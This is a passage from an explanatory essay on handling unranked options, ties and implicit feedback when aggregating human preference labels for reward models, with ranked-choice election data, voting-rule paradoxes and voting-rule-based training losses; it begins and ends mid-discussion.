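The fit puts Flora ahead because Flora beat Bryant by a much wider margin than Vance did. If the developer instead records each pair of unranked options as a tie, worth half a win to each, every ballot covers all three pairs. The fitted order then matches the order from the averaged Borda count, as expected from the Borda theorem, and Flora's lead in the scores shrinks from 0.12 to about 0.01.

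Deleting the incomplete rankings does far more damage. Without the single-choice ballots, Vance loses to Flora by 2,685 to 1,094 and even to Bryant by 2,344 to 1,435. Vance therefore finishes last, despite having a majority of first choices on the full set of ballots. The deletion removes the ballots of 79% of Vance's supporters, but only 41% of Flora's and 36% of Bryant's.

Deleting incomplete ballots is therefore safe only if the people who cast them have much the same preferences as everyone else. Dropping single-choice ballots would also change Oakland's result, removing the cycle and making Manigo, who had the fewest first choices, the head-to-head winner against both rivals. In Alaska's 2022 special election for the US House, deleting single-choice ballots would have raised Nick Begich's share against Mary Peltola from 52.6% to 57.9% without changing the order. All five of Fox and Bruyns's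 versions also elect Begich in that race, so uneven gaps in the rankings do not always affect the outcome.

The District 6 ballots cannot show why Vance's supporters stopped ranking candidates. Fox and Bruyns point to the partisan lineup. More than 90% of the voters who put an independent first ranked Vance last or not at all, and many Vance voters may have disliked both independents equally. These Vance voters may also have expected him to win and seen no use for a second choice.

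Evidence from more elections fits that second explanation. In *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, McCune and Wilson (2026) report that in American three-candidate elections where nobody has more than 70% of the first choices, the median share of ballots ranking only one candidate is about 35%. The share is usually much higher when one candidate dominates, presumably because voters know that only their favorite can win. Annotators may likewise stop after naming a response that is obviously best. If so, deleting short rankings would discard some of the clearest judgments in the dataset.

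### Filling gaps from longer ballots

Another approach is to complete short ballots in proportion to the longer ballots that start the same way. McCune and Wilson do this for contests with three candidates. Suppose 100 voters rank only A, 30 rank A, B, C and 20 rank A, C, B. Their method turns 60 of the single-choice ballots into A, B, C and the other 40 into A, C, B.

In District 6, about 70% of the Vance supporters who made a second choice picked Flora. The method therefore gives Flora second place on 2,727 of the 3,907 ballots that ranked Vance alone. With all the gaps filled this way, Vance still beats Flora head-to-head, 5,024 to 4,495, keeping the majority he lost under deletion. But Flora's lead in the Borda count grows from 92.5 points to 1,538.

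That larger lead depends on 1,053 voters being a good guide to the preferences of 3,907 others. With the filled-in choices on the remaining ballots unchanged, Flora wins the Borda count only if more than about 30% of the Vance-only voters preferred Flora to Bryant. The estimate of 70% leaves a wide margin for error, but voters who declined to choose between the independents may well differ from those who chose.

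McCune and Wilson also show how strongly a statistic can depend on the way researchers handle gaps. They reduced 1,128 Scottish elections to their last three candidates and counted how often the IRV winner had the lowest Borda score:

| Treatment of single-choice ballots | Scottish elections in which the IRV winner had the lowest Borda score |
|---|---|
| Averaged | 4 |
| Zero points for unranked candidates | 10 |
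| Filled in proportion to longer ballots | 17 |
| Modified | 57 |

In 401 American elections, the same four methods each produced at most one case. Most of the Scottish elections filled several seats, and reducing a large field to three candidates leaves many ballots with only one choice. Both make the Scottish figures more sensitive to the convention for unranked candidates than figures from an ordinary three-candidate race would be.

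*Proportional Representation in Practice* (Bardal, Brill and colleagues, 2025) fills in longer lists one place at a time. To add a third choice to a ballot with two names, the researchers look at what voters with the same first two choices did next, then repeat this for the fourth. They completed ballots from 1,070 Scottish elections this way to check whether short ballots had distorted their findings about proportional representation. In the original data, every possible set of winners passed a standard test of proportionality in 27.5% of the elections. After they completed the ballots, the figure was 21.8%, and they describe their overall results as very similar.

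That is good evidence that their conclusions do not depend much on the missing choices, at least if voters who stopped early would have continued like voters with the same opening choices who ranked more options. Both filling methods assume this, so the result does not show that the added choices are correct. Because few of the original ballots were complete, most of the lower rankings come from a small group of voters.

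A developer who fills gaps should also keep the filled-in choices separate from the real ones. In District 6, filling turns 1,053 second choices by Vance supporters into 4,960 without adding new information. Training on the filled data as if every ranking were real would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. The developer can fill the gaps several times under different assumptions and check whether the order of the responses changes.

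### Ties and "cannot judge" answers

Many labeling forms replace some of these blanks with explicit options. In an annotation protocol from *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators choose among "A", "B", "Tie" and "Both bad / cannot judge". They may use "Tie" freely, but only for responses that are equally good by the stated criterion.

The last option still uses one answer for both "both responses are bad" and "I didn't judge them." If each had its own button, a developer could rank two bad responses below an acceptable one and exclude pairs the person didn't judge.

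The ordinary Bradley-Terry formula has no outcome for a tie. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, note that developers commonly discard tied pairs, and cite the teams behind Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2 for selecting only pairs with a clear difference. They tested two older formulas that give ties a probability of their own. One of these, published by Rao and Kupper in 1967, assumes that people cannot detect a difference below some threshold:

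P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + ν × exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Swapping the two scores in the formula gives the chance that B beats A, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. With ν = 1 there are no ties, and the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Chen and colleagues set ν to 3, so two equally good responses tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. If A leads by two points, A wins 71% of the time, B wins 4%, and they tie 25%.

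They then added tied pairs to the training data for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model without a separate reward model. For translation, they generated 32 versions of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs made translations worse in ordinary DPO, which had to treat the slightly higher-scoring version as the winner, but not with the formulas that allow for ties. Tied pairs also kept the trained model closer to its starting point, since a tie does not train the model to favor either response more than before.

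These ties came from automatic scores, not from people who said they had no preference. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) lists the lack of human-labeled data with ties as a limitation of its experiments. Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, which includes an "about the same" option, has since supplied some. The tie formulas also suit only one of the three meanings of a gap. Using them for responses that an annotator never read would push their scores together for no reason.

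Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer or declare a draw. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three sets of these votes, with about 106,000, 24,000 and 30,000 comparisons, and found that between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws. The rating systems it examined treat a draw as a sign that the two models are equally strong, and move their ratings closer together.

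Tang and colleagues found that ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes in 11 of 12 tests, even though the predictions still had to cover draws. Average accuracy rose by 0.5% to 3%, depending on the rating system. Leaving out an equal number of votes at random did not produce this gain, so using less data does not explain it.

The type of question explains some of the draws. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rate 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the questions it rated easiest and 35% more likely on those it rated least subjective. The gap between the ratings of the two models being compared made almost no difference.

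Ties may still be useful for training a reward model. If two chatbots both name the capital of France correctly, a tie is little evidence of which chatbot is better overall, but it correctly records that the two answers are equally good. The finding matters more for data cleaning, because if annotators behave like Chatbot Arena's users, discarding ties will remove a larger share of easy and factual prompts than of other prompts.

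### Are annotators' gaps random?

Statisticians call data missing at random if, given the recorded information, the chance that a value is missing does not depend on the value itself. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) assumes that human labels are missing at random, so the chance of collecting one can depend on the prompt and the AI outputs, but not on the judgment the person would have given. This assumption is realistic when researchers decide which items to send for labeling, as they do in this method, but much less certain when annotators decide what to skip.

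Feedback from ordinary users shows how the assumption can fail. A user who copies an answer probably liked it, but one who does not copy it may have liked it too. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a copy as requiring both that the user likes the answer and that the user tends to act on answers of that kind. People often copy facts into a document, for example, but rarely copy a casual conversation.

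Suppose users like 60% of factual answers and copy 80% of the ones they like, while they like 80% of conversational answers and copy only 10% of those. The copying rates are

0.6 × 0.8 = 48% for factual answers

0.8 × 0.1 = 8% for conversational answers

A developer who counts every answer users didn't copy as disliked would conclude that users greatly prefer the factual answers, when they actually like the conversational ones more often.

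Wang and colleagues train one model to estimate how likely users are to like an answer and another to estimate how likely they are to act. Each uncopied answer then counts partly as liked and partly as disliked, according to those estimates. They tested the method on three datasets with known labels, using R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the predictions explain:

| Dataset | R² when every gap counts as a dislike | R² with Wang and colleagues' method |
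|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.79 |

The method helped less when people gave feedback more often. On UltraFeedback, its advantage in R² fell from about 0.65 when users acted on 10% of the answers they liked to about 0.10 when they acted on 90%.

Wang and colleagues created the gaps by hiding labels according to rules they chose, so their experiment shows how non-random gaps can affect a reward model, but not what gaps real people leave. Their guarantee of unbiased results also requires the two estimates to be right. If users copy 8% of the answers, they could like 80% and copy a tenth of those, or like 10% and copy four-fifths of those. Separating the two cases takes additional information or assumptions.

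No published study appears to test directly whether paid annotators leave responses unranked at random. Election evidence and the pattern of draws on Chatbot Arena both give reason to doubt that they do, but voters and website users differ from people paid to follow instructions. Annotators may be less likely to stop after ranking a favorite and more likely to stop because they are tired.

A developer could test this at modest cost. After annotators submit their rankings, the developer would pick a random sample of those who stopped early and ask whether they had read the remaining responses. Those who had would then rank the rest, with "no preference" allowed. If their choices resemble those of annotators whose rankings began the same way and who ranked everything unprompted, filling gaps from longer rankings is reasonable. If not, the developer can use the follow-up answers to correct the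 data. In District 6, about a hundred such answers from Vance-only voters would have been enough to tell whether 70% or 30% of them preferred Flora to Bryant.

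## How voting rules perform on real ballots

Changing how a Borda count treats blanks altered the winner in fewer than one in ten of the elections that Fox and Bruyns recounted. Switching to a different voting rule can matter more. Researchers have measured this effect by recounting published ballots under rules other than the one each election used.

### How often the rules agree

A 2024 study by McCune and McCune, summarized by Fox and Bruyns, compared the winners of American ranked-ballot elections under many rules. Every pair of rules elected the same candidate in a large majority of elections, with the lowest agreement, about 76%, between plurality and a version of the Borda count. *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods*, a summary from the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy, covers a larger recount of about 4,000 elections. It reports that in real elections IRV agreed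 "an overwhelming amount of the time" with Condorcet methods, which always elect the Condorcet winner if there is one.

The pattern extends beyond politics. Boehmer and Schaar (2023), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, turned sports results, music charts and quality-of-life indicators into rankings. A Formula 1 season, for example, became an election in which each race ranks the drivers. Each test election had 15 options and 30 rankings, so it was closer in size to an annotation project than a statewide vote is. Average agreement was 0.96 between IRV and plurality with a runoff, and 0.74 between the Borda count and plurality. IRV and the runoff tend to produce the same result because both eliminate options with few first choices. The Borda count is less similar to plurality because it gives points for every position in a ranking, while plurality counts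 only first choices.

Agreement on the winner is less useful to a developer than to an election official, because a reward model has to score every response, and two rules can elect the same candidate but rank the others differently. The political studies also use many of the same public files from the United States, Scotland and Australia, so their findings are not fully independent.

Every recount also depends on the assumption that people would have marked the same ballots under any rule. Voters cast most of these political ballots under IRV or its multi-seat version, the single transferable vote. Under a Borda count, some of them would have had a reason to rank a strong rival of their favorite below candidates they liked less, and different candidates might have run. This is less of a problem for annotation if the annotators do not know how the developer will combine their rankings.

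### The August 2022 special election in Alaska

The rules disagreed in Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022. The Democrat Mary Peltola faced two Republicans, Nick Begich and Sarah Palin. Fox and Bruyns give these ballot counts, without write-in candidates:

| First choice | Ranked nobody else | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begich | 11,181 | – | 27,165 | 15,488 | 53,834 |
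| Palin | 21,177 | 34,155 | – | 3,678 | 59,010 |
| Peltola | 23,650 | 47,407 | 4,699 | – | 75,756 |

Begich had the fewest first choices and went out first under IRV. Peltola then beat Palin by 91,244 to 86,175.

Begich would have beaten either Palin or Peltola head-to-head. Against Palin, Begich would have had 101,241 votes, from 53,834 first choices and 47,407 Peltola voters who ranked Begich second. Palin would have had 63,709, from 59,010 first choices and 4,699 Peltola voters who ranked Palin second. Against Peltola, Begich would have won by 87,989 to 79,434. Begich lost under IRV because it never counted the second choices of Palin's or Peltola's supporters.

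Begich would beat Palin head-to-head even if everyone who ranked only Peltola preferred Palin to him, because his margin is larger than the number of those voters. His lead over Peltola is less secure. It would disappear if more than 70% of the 21,177 people who ranked only Palin preferred Peltola to Begich. This is unlikely, since just under 10% of Palin's supporters who made a second choice picked Peltola.

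A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the three contests, excluding pairs in which a voter ranked neither candidate, gives Begich a score of about 0.36, Peltola 0.15 and Palin 0.

| Comparison | First candidate's actual share | Share implied by the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Begich against Palin | 61.4% | 58.8% |
| Begich against Peltola | 52.6% | 55.1% |
| Peltola against Palin | 51.4% | 53.8% |

Unlike in District 6, the fit finds the Condorcet winner here, because Begich also wins the Borda count.

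What voters are asked can matter as much as the voting rule. If each voter had named only a favorite, and a developer had counted that favorite as beating both other candidates, the fitted scores would be 0.34 for Peltola, 0.09 for Palin and 0 for Begich. Begich would fall from first to last, even though no voter's opinion had changed. A developer who asks annotators only for the best of several responses could likewise underrate a response that is many people's second choice but few people's first.

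### How often IRV goes wrong

Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, searched 182 elections for several known failures of IRV. No candidate in these elections had a majority of first choices. The table counts the elections they describe as showing each failure:

| Failure | What happens | Elections |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet failure | The Condorcet winner loses | 2 |
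| Spoiler effect | Removing one or more losing candidates changes the winner | 3 |
| Upward monotonicity paradox | Moving the winner up on some ballots makes that candidate lose | 3 |
| Downward monotonicity paradox | Moving a loser down on some ballots makes that candidate win | 2 |
| No-show paradox | Some voters would get a result they prefer by staying home | 1 |
| Compromise failure | Some voters could elect someone they prefer to the winner by moving that candidate to first place | 7 |
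| Majoritarian failure | The winner ends with no more than half of all the ballots cast | 95 |

The percentages in their summary correspond to one case fewer each for upward monotonicity and compromise. Apart from majoritarian failures, only eight of the 182 elections had any of these problems. The true number could be higher, because their software may miss some monotonicity or no-show paradoxes. But they left out elections where a candidate won a majority of first choices. These problems cannot arise in such elections, so including them would lower the rates.

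The Alaska special election shows every failure in the table except the downward paradox. If 6,000 people who ranked only Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second, Peltola would have lost, because Palin would have been eliminated in third place and Begich would have beaten Peltola in the last round. A developer should be wary of any rule that allows this, because new labels in favor of a response could lower its position. The Borda count does not allow it, since moving an option up a complete ranking adds to its points and takes points only from the options it passes.

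In both Condorcet failures, IRV eliminated a candidate who had the fewest first choices of the last three but beat each of the other two head-to-head. In the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, that candidate was Andy Montroll, and IRV elected Bob Kiss.

Majoritarian failures mostly reflect short ballots. They occurred in 57 of the 72 elections where a limit on ballot length kept voters from ranking every candidate, but in only 38 of the other 110. If many voters have no preference between the finalists, no rule can produce a majority for either.

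IRV can also elect a candidate who looks weak by other standards. McCune and Wilson give an example with 19 voters:

| Number of voters | 1st choice | 2nd choice | 3rd choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A | B | C |
| 8 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 1 | C | B | A |

IRV eliminates C, and A beats B by 10 to 9. But A has the lowest Borda score, 16 to B's 23 and C's 18, and nine of the 19 voters put A last. McCune and Wilson also measured weakness by a candidate's average distance from the voters in simulated elections, where voters and candidates have positions on one or two political dimensions. In most of their models, IRV elected the weakest candidate no more than 5% of the time, whichever definition they used. In some, the rate for the distance measure was above 20%. Higher rates occurred only when the electorate was extremely polarized.

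Apart from ties, IRV cannot elect a candidate who loses to every rival head-to-head, because that candidate would lose the final round. McCune and Wilson also prove that, with three candidates and complete ballots, IRV cannot elect the one with the most last places if voters' preferences follow a single left-to-right order. Preferences about chatbot answers may have no such order, because some people want brevity, others want detail, and others care mainly about tone.

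### Condorcet winners in large and small groups

Copeland and other head-to-head rules are easiest to defend when a Condorcet winner exists. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, counted how often that happens in four collections of rankings:

| Collection | Number | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| US elections | 538 | 536 (99.6%) |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 1,056 (98.7%) |
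| Australian elections | 328 | 328 (100%) |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 16,425 (73.6%) |

The two American exceptions are Oakland's 2022 school board race and a 2021 city council race in Minneapolis. The Minneapolis race, in which about 10,000 people voted, was almost a three-way tie. Head to head, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by fewer than 20.

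The polls come from a free website that anyone can use to rank options. Those with a Condorcet winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options, whereas the American elections averaged 70,794 voters and five candidates. *Condorcet winner criterion*, an article in the online voting encyclopedia Electowiki, cites an analysis by Andrew Myers, who runs the polling website. He found a Condorcet winner in 83% of nonpolitical polls with at least ten votes and in 98.8% of those with at least 300. The number of voters therefore probably explains much of the gap, although large polls may also cover different subjects or offer fewer options.

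The number of voters matters partly because small groups tie more often. If ten people are each equally likely to prefer A or B, they split five to five about 25% of the time. For 1,000 people, the chance of an exact tie is 2.5%. With nine options, a leader that ties with even one of the other eight is not a Condorcet winner.

A small group can also produce a clear majority for the wrong option. In Alaska, 52.6% of voters with a recorded preference between Begich and Peltola preferred Begich. Random groups of those voters would give Begich a majority this often:

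| Size of group | Groups with a majority for Begich |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 101 | 70% |
| 1,001 | 95% |

In a contest this close, a majority of five people would pick the candidate most voters prefer only slightly more often than a coin toss would. Because 61.4% of voters ranked Begich above Palin, a majority of five would favor Begich over Palin about 71% of the time.

With five annotators per prompt, sampling error is likely to matter more than the difference between Copeland and Borda. A Condorcet rule often produces no winner, which makes the problem visible. A Borda count or a Bradley-Terry fit turns the same cycle or near-tie into scores, and small gaps between those scores can look meaningful. A developer who trains on such scores could still count the head-to-head majorities for each prompt and collect more labels where no response beats all the others.

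### When separate groups are pooled

Developers often combine batches of labels from different annotators, dates or countries. They might expect that a response that comes first in every batch will come first in the combined data. IRV does not guarantee this. McCune and Wilson (2025), in *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox*, demonstrate the problem with a 2022 race for the Alaska Senate, in District E. They split the actual ballots into two parts in such a way that Roger Holland wins both:

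| | Part 1 | Part 2 | All ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giessel, first choices | 2,939 | 2,714 | 5,653 |
| Holland, first choices | 2,689 | 2,846 | 5,535 |
| Cacy, first choices | 2,618 | 2,903 | 5,521 |
| Last round | Holland beats Giessel, 3,107 to 2,939 | Holland beats Cacy, 5,057 to 2,903 | Giessel beats Holland, 7,883 to 5,953 |

Holland wins both parts, but against a different opponent in each. In Part 2, Giessel is eliminated first, and Giessel's voters help Holland beat Cacy. In the full count, Giessel reaches the final round and beats Holland by a wide margin. Cacy, who had the fewest first-choice votes in the full count, wins both parts when the same ballots are split another way.

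McCune and Wilson conclude that three-candidate IRV elections are highly susceptible to this paradox. However, they count an election as susceptible if any split of its ballots would produce the paradox, even a split chosen for that purpose, so batches that arise naturally would produce it less often. An election in which one candidate has a majority of first choices is immune, because that candidate must also have a majority in at least one part.

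Borda scores avoid the paradox because they add up across batches. If everyone ranks the same options and A has the most points in each batch, A has the most points overall. The mathematician Peyton Young proved that, among rules that meet a few other basic conditions, only those that give points for each place have this guarantee. The Copeland rule doesn't give points for each place, so it lacks the guarantee. But head-to-head votes also add up, so an option that is the Condorcet winner in both batches is the Condorcet winner overall. The Copeland rule can therefore produce the paradox only if at least one batch has no Condorcet winner, which is more likely when batches are small.

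A Bradley-Terry fit loses the Borda count's protection if the batches compare different pairs. Suppose two groups of annotators compare responses A and B with a third response, C, but never with each other:

| | A beats C | B beats C |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 9 of 10 (90%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| Second group | 27 of 90 (30%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Combined | 36 of 100 (36%) | 74 of 100 (74%) |

Each group's labels put A above B when fitted separately, but fitting them together gives B a score about 1.6 points higher than A's, because most of B's comparisons came from the group that disliked C. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Developers can prevent it by giving every group the same mix of pairs, and detect it by fitting each group separately before combining the data.

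### Which rules survive short ballots

Limiting ballot length seldom changes the winner of an IRV election if voters can rank at least three candidates, but other rules use the lower places differently. Ayadi, Ben Amor and Lang (2020) tested six rules in *Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots* by cutting complete rankings to the top few places and checking how often each rule still elected the same candidate as with the full rankings.

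Their simulated voters follow the Mallows model, in which every ranking is a noisy copy of one reference order. A ranking becomes less likely by a factor φ for each pair of candidates that it puts in the opposite order from the reference. With φ = 0.8, for example, a ranking that reverses one pair is 80% as likely as the reference order itself. With φ = 1, all rankings are equally likely. The table shows the results for seven candidates when voters rank only their top two:

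| Rule | 100 voters, φ = 0.8 | 100 voters, φ = 0.9 | 500 voters, φ = 0.9 | 100 voters, φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | 95.8% | 89.5% | 95.2% | 87.2% |
| IRV | 88.2% | 74.2% | 84.6% | 57.6% |
| Borda count (averaged) | 85.3% | 77.2% | 87.3% | 57.6% |
| Maximin | 87.2% | 73.5% | 86.9% | 52.0% |
| Ranked pairs | 87.1% | 72.5% | 86.2% | 55.8% |
| Copeland | 82.2% | 62.0% | 83.8% | 45.8% |

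The harmonic rule gives one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third place, and so on. Maximin elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is the least bad.

Harmonic's lead is little evidence of its quality. Ayadi and colleagues compare each rule with its own result on full ballots, so a rule does well if it barely uses the places cut from the ballots. Plurality, which counts only first choices, would score 100%. The same caution applies to *Partially Informed Elections* (Stein, 2023), an independent researcher's simulation of four other methods. Plurality with a runoff was the most resistant to shortened ballots, but it also relies heavily on first choices.

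A developer can learn more by comparing the remaining five rules. They perform similarly when the group is large or mostly agrees, but the Copeland rule does worst when the group is small and divided. A missing preference can turn a candidate's narrow majority into a defeat, which takes away a whole win under the Copeland rule but only a few points under the Borda count.

Results on real ballots were similar. Ayadi and colleagues drew random samples from 3,662 rankings of the 12 candidates in Dublin North's 2002 election. With samples of 50 voters and only each voter's top three choices, the harmonic rule picked the same winner as it did with full ballots 92% of the time, IRV did so 82% of the time, and the other rules about 75%. All of the rules became reliable as the samples grew.

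They also calculated the worst-case loss. If voters rank their top three of nine options and unranked options get no points, the true Borda winner could have up to about 2.5 times the score of the option elected from the short ballots. For the Copeland rule there is no limit, because the option elected from the short ballots can be one that would lose every head-to-head contest on the full ballots. These cases are contrived, and average losses in the simulations and in Dublin were far smaller. Still, the worst cases are a reason to prefer Borda-like scores when a developer has only short lists and cannot check the result.

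Which candidates voters leave unranked matters as much as how many. *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates* (Bentert and Skowron, 2019) compared asking each voter to rank their few favorite candidates with asking each voter to rank a few candidates drawn at random. The random method was usually better for recovering the results of Borda-like rules and maximin, except when preferences had little or no structure. Having each voter rank two random candidates gave fairly good guarantees for the Borda count, but maximin needed longer rankings.

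If each Alaska voter had compared one randomly chosen pair of candidates, Begich would have been expected to beat both opponents, and a Borda count of the answers would have put Begich first. Asking the same voters only for their favorite puts Begich last. Random pairs compare every candidate equally often with every other, so the share of comparisons a candidate wins is an unbiased estimate of that candidate's Borda score. Favorites-only lists leave out the middle of the ranking, where a compromise candidate gets most of their support.

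Unlike the Borda count, IRV starts from each person's first choice, which random pairs do not reveal. Random pairs are therefore good data for a Borda-like fit but poor data for IRV. A developer who collects only favorites can run a plurality count but lacks much of the data that the Borda count and the Copeland rule require. Developers should therefore choose a rule before designing the labeling form.

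### Agreement and correctness

A rule that picks the same winner from incomplete ballots as from full ones may still miss the best option. Testing for that requires questions with a known correct order. *Minimising the Rank Aggregation Error* (de Weerdt, Gerding and Stein, 2016) reports such tests with noisy, incomplete votes. The Copeland rule came closer to the correct ranking than the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking that conflicts with the fewest individual preferences between pairs. Copeland was the least stable of the six rules in Ayadi and colleagues' simulations, but those compared each rule's winner with its own full-ballot winner, not with a known correct answer.

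If a question has a correct answer and annotators are right more often than not, adding independent annotators makes the majority more reliable. Condorcet proved this for two options. If each annotator is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. Under these conditions, agreement between voting rules is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the result does not depend on one way of counting.

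Elections rarely have a hidden correct ranking for a count to discover, because voters want different things. A count can still produce a fair compromise. In *Can Statistical Models Capture Mamdani's Success?*, Pearce, Lipman and colleagues (2026) built a statistical model whose best fit always matches the outcome of a ranked-choice count, and applied it to New York's 2025 Democratic primary for mayor. The model described the ballots poorly, including the first and second choices, but a model that allowed for several groups of voters with different tastes fitted well.

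Changing the voting rule cannot correct a mistake that most annotators share. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer a confident but false answer to an accurate one, plurality, IRV, the Borda count, the Copeland rule and a Bradley-Terry fit will all rank the false answer first.

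## Training methods built on other voting rules

When annotators want different things, the voting rule can determine whose preferences win. The standard Bradley-Terry fit works much like a Borda count, so in the example with five people and three colors, it ranks red first even though a majority prefers blue. Developers who would rather follow the majority can change the labels or the loss, or avoid giving each response a single score.

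### Majority labels

The simplest change is to replace annotators' individual choices between each pair of responses with one label for the response that more of them preferred. The developer then fits Bradley-Terry scores as usual. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that these scores follow the Copeland rule.

The proof relies on the same equality of averages as the Borda theorem. Majority labels replace the share of people who prefer one response to another with 0 or 1, so a response's average depends only on how many contests it wins. In the color example, blue beats both red and green 3 to 2, and red beats green 5 to 0, so blue has two wins, red has one and green has none.

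These three labels agree on one order, so the fit needs a small penalty to keep the scores from growing without limit. With a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the squared scores, blue gets 1.76, red 0 and green −1.76. Blue leads red by as much as red leads green, although one majority was 3 to 2 and the other was unanimous.

Losing this information affects fine-tuning. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) points out that without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, two sets of scores with the same order lead to the same language model. With the penalty, the sizes of the gaps between scores also matter, and majority labels do not measure them.

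Majority labels can make the completion convention less important. In Alaska's State House District 6, the Borda winner depended on how the count treated blanks, but the winning margin in each head-to-head contest was larger than the number of voters who had ranked neither candidate. In the least secure contest, Flora led Bryant by 4,274 votes, while 3,907 voters had ranked only Vance. Majority labels therefore put Vance first, Flora second and Bryant third under any convention.

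The method needs several annotators for each pair, because a single annotator's choice is already the majority label and nothing changes. Three is the smallest number that can outvote one unusual answer, and an odd number avoids ties. Xiao and colleagues do not recommend a number but acknowledge that the method needs far more labels than developers usually collect.

How many are enough depends on how close the contests are. Suppose 60% of people prefer one response to each of eight others, and different annotators judge each pair:

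| Annotators per pair | Chance of winning one contest | Chance of winning all eight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 2% |
| 3 | 65% | 3% |
| 11 | 75% | 10% |
| 101 | 98% | 84% |

A response can come first under the Copeland rule without winning every contest, so the last column overstates the problem. Still, using three annotators is barely better than using one when opinion is this divided.

To explain why standard training works well in practice, Xiao and colleagues also prove that if exactly one person judges each pair, and one response wins all its comparisons, standard training gives that response the highest score. But one person's choice then stands in for the majority, and the table shows how rarely it would match the wider population. The proof also assumes that each response's score can be set independently. A real reward model learns from many similar prompts at once, so it probably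 averages their labels and ends up closer to a Borda count.

Copeland-like training may already be common where several people judge each pair. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems take a majority vote before fitting a model and treat the minority's choices as noise.

### A different loss

The Bradley-Terry loss keeps growing as the scores contradict a label more strongly. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, propose losses that level off. For one label, their Soft Kemeny loss is

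loss = 1 / (1 + exp((r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / τ))

where τ controls how sharply the loss changes around a tie:

| Lead of the chosen response | Bradley-Terry loss | Soft Kemeny, τ = 1 | Soft Kemeny, τ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 2 points | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −2 points | 2.13 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| −5 points | 5.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

With a small τ, each label adds about 1 to the loss if the scores contradict it and about 0 if they match it. The total is then about the number of contradicted labels, which the Kemeny rule minimizes. In the color example, the order blue, red, green contradicts four of the 15 individual preferences, while red, blue, green contradicts five. The Kemeny rule always puts a Condorcet winner first. The developer can compute this loss from individual choices, without grouping them by pair as majority labels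 require.

The flat parts of the curve make training harder. If a pair's scores are in the wrong order by five points, the Bradley-Terry loss pushes them toward the right order about 150 times as strongly as Soft Kemeny does with τ = 1. An and colleagues prove that the push is always in the right direction, but they do not claim that training will reach the best ranking.

They also propose a Soft Copeland loss. With d for the chosen response's lead, it is

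loss = −tanh(b × (1 / (1 + exp(−d/τ)) − 1/2)) + (λ/2) × d²

where b controls how quickly the curve flattens and λ penalizes large gaps. The name promises more than the theorems establish. An and colleagues prove that the best gap for a single pair favors the majority. They also prove that, for scores already fixed, the tanh term turns into a count of wins minus losses as the curve becomes steep. Neither result shows that the best scores for a whole dataset follow the Copeland rule.

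The algebra suggests that training on individual labels instead of majority labels follows other rules. With a steep curve and a tiny λ, the total loss again depends on the number of contradicted labels, as in the Kemeny rule. With a large λ, the gaps between scores stay so small that the curve is almost straight, and the best scores are proportional to Borda scores measured from their average. A developer who wants the Copeland rule should therefore use majority labels. The difference matters mainly when majorities form a cycle, because the Kemeny and Copeland rules otherwise give the same order.

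An and colleagues tested the losses on synthetic preferences among five, seven or nine options, fitting a separate score to each option rather than training a language model. In populations with several kinds of taste, Soft Kemeny always ranked the Condorcet winner first, while the Bradley-Terry loss often failed to. Soft Copeland was unreliable near ties.

### Maximal lotteries

No set of scores can represent a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the votes, the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every contest. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that a more detailed reward model distinguishes more responses but may also uncover more cycles among them. In the paper's tests, which included data on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, an intermediate level of detail often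 fitted best.

A language model can give different answers on different occasions, so it does not need a single winner. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for the responses that no other set beats on average. Finding one means solving a game in which two players each choose a response without seeing the other's choice. The player whose response the majority prefers gains the majority margin between the two responses, and the other player loses the same amount.

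The cycle of 23 voters from Conitzer and colleagues gives the following payoffs to the player who chooses the row:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B | Opponent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
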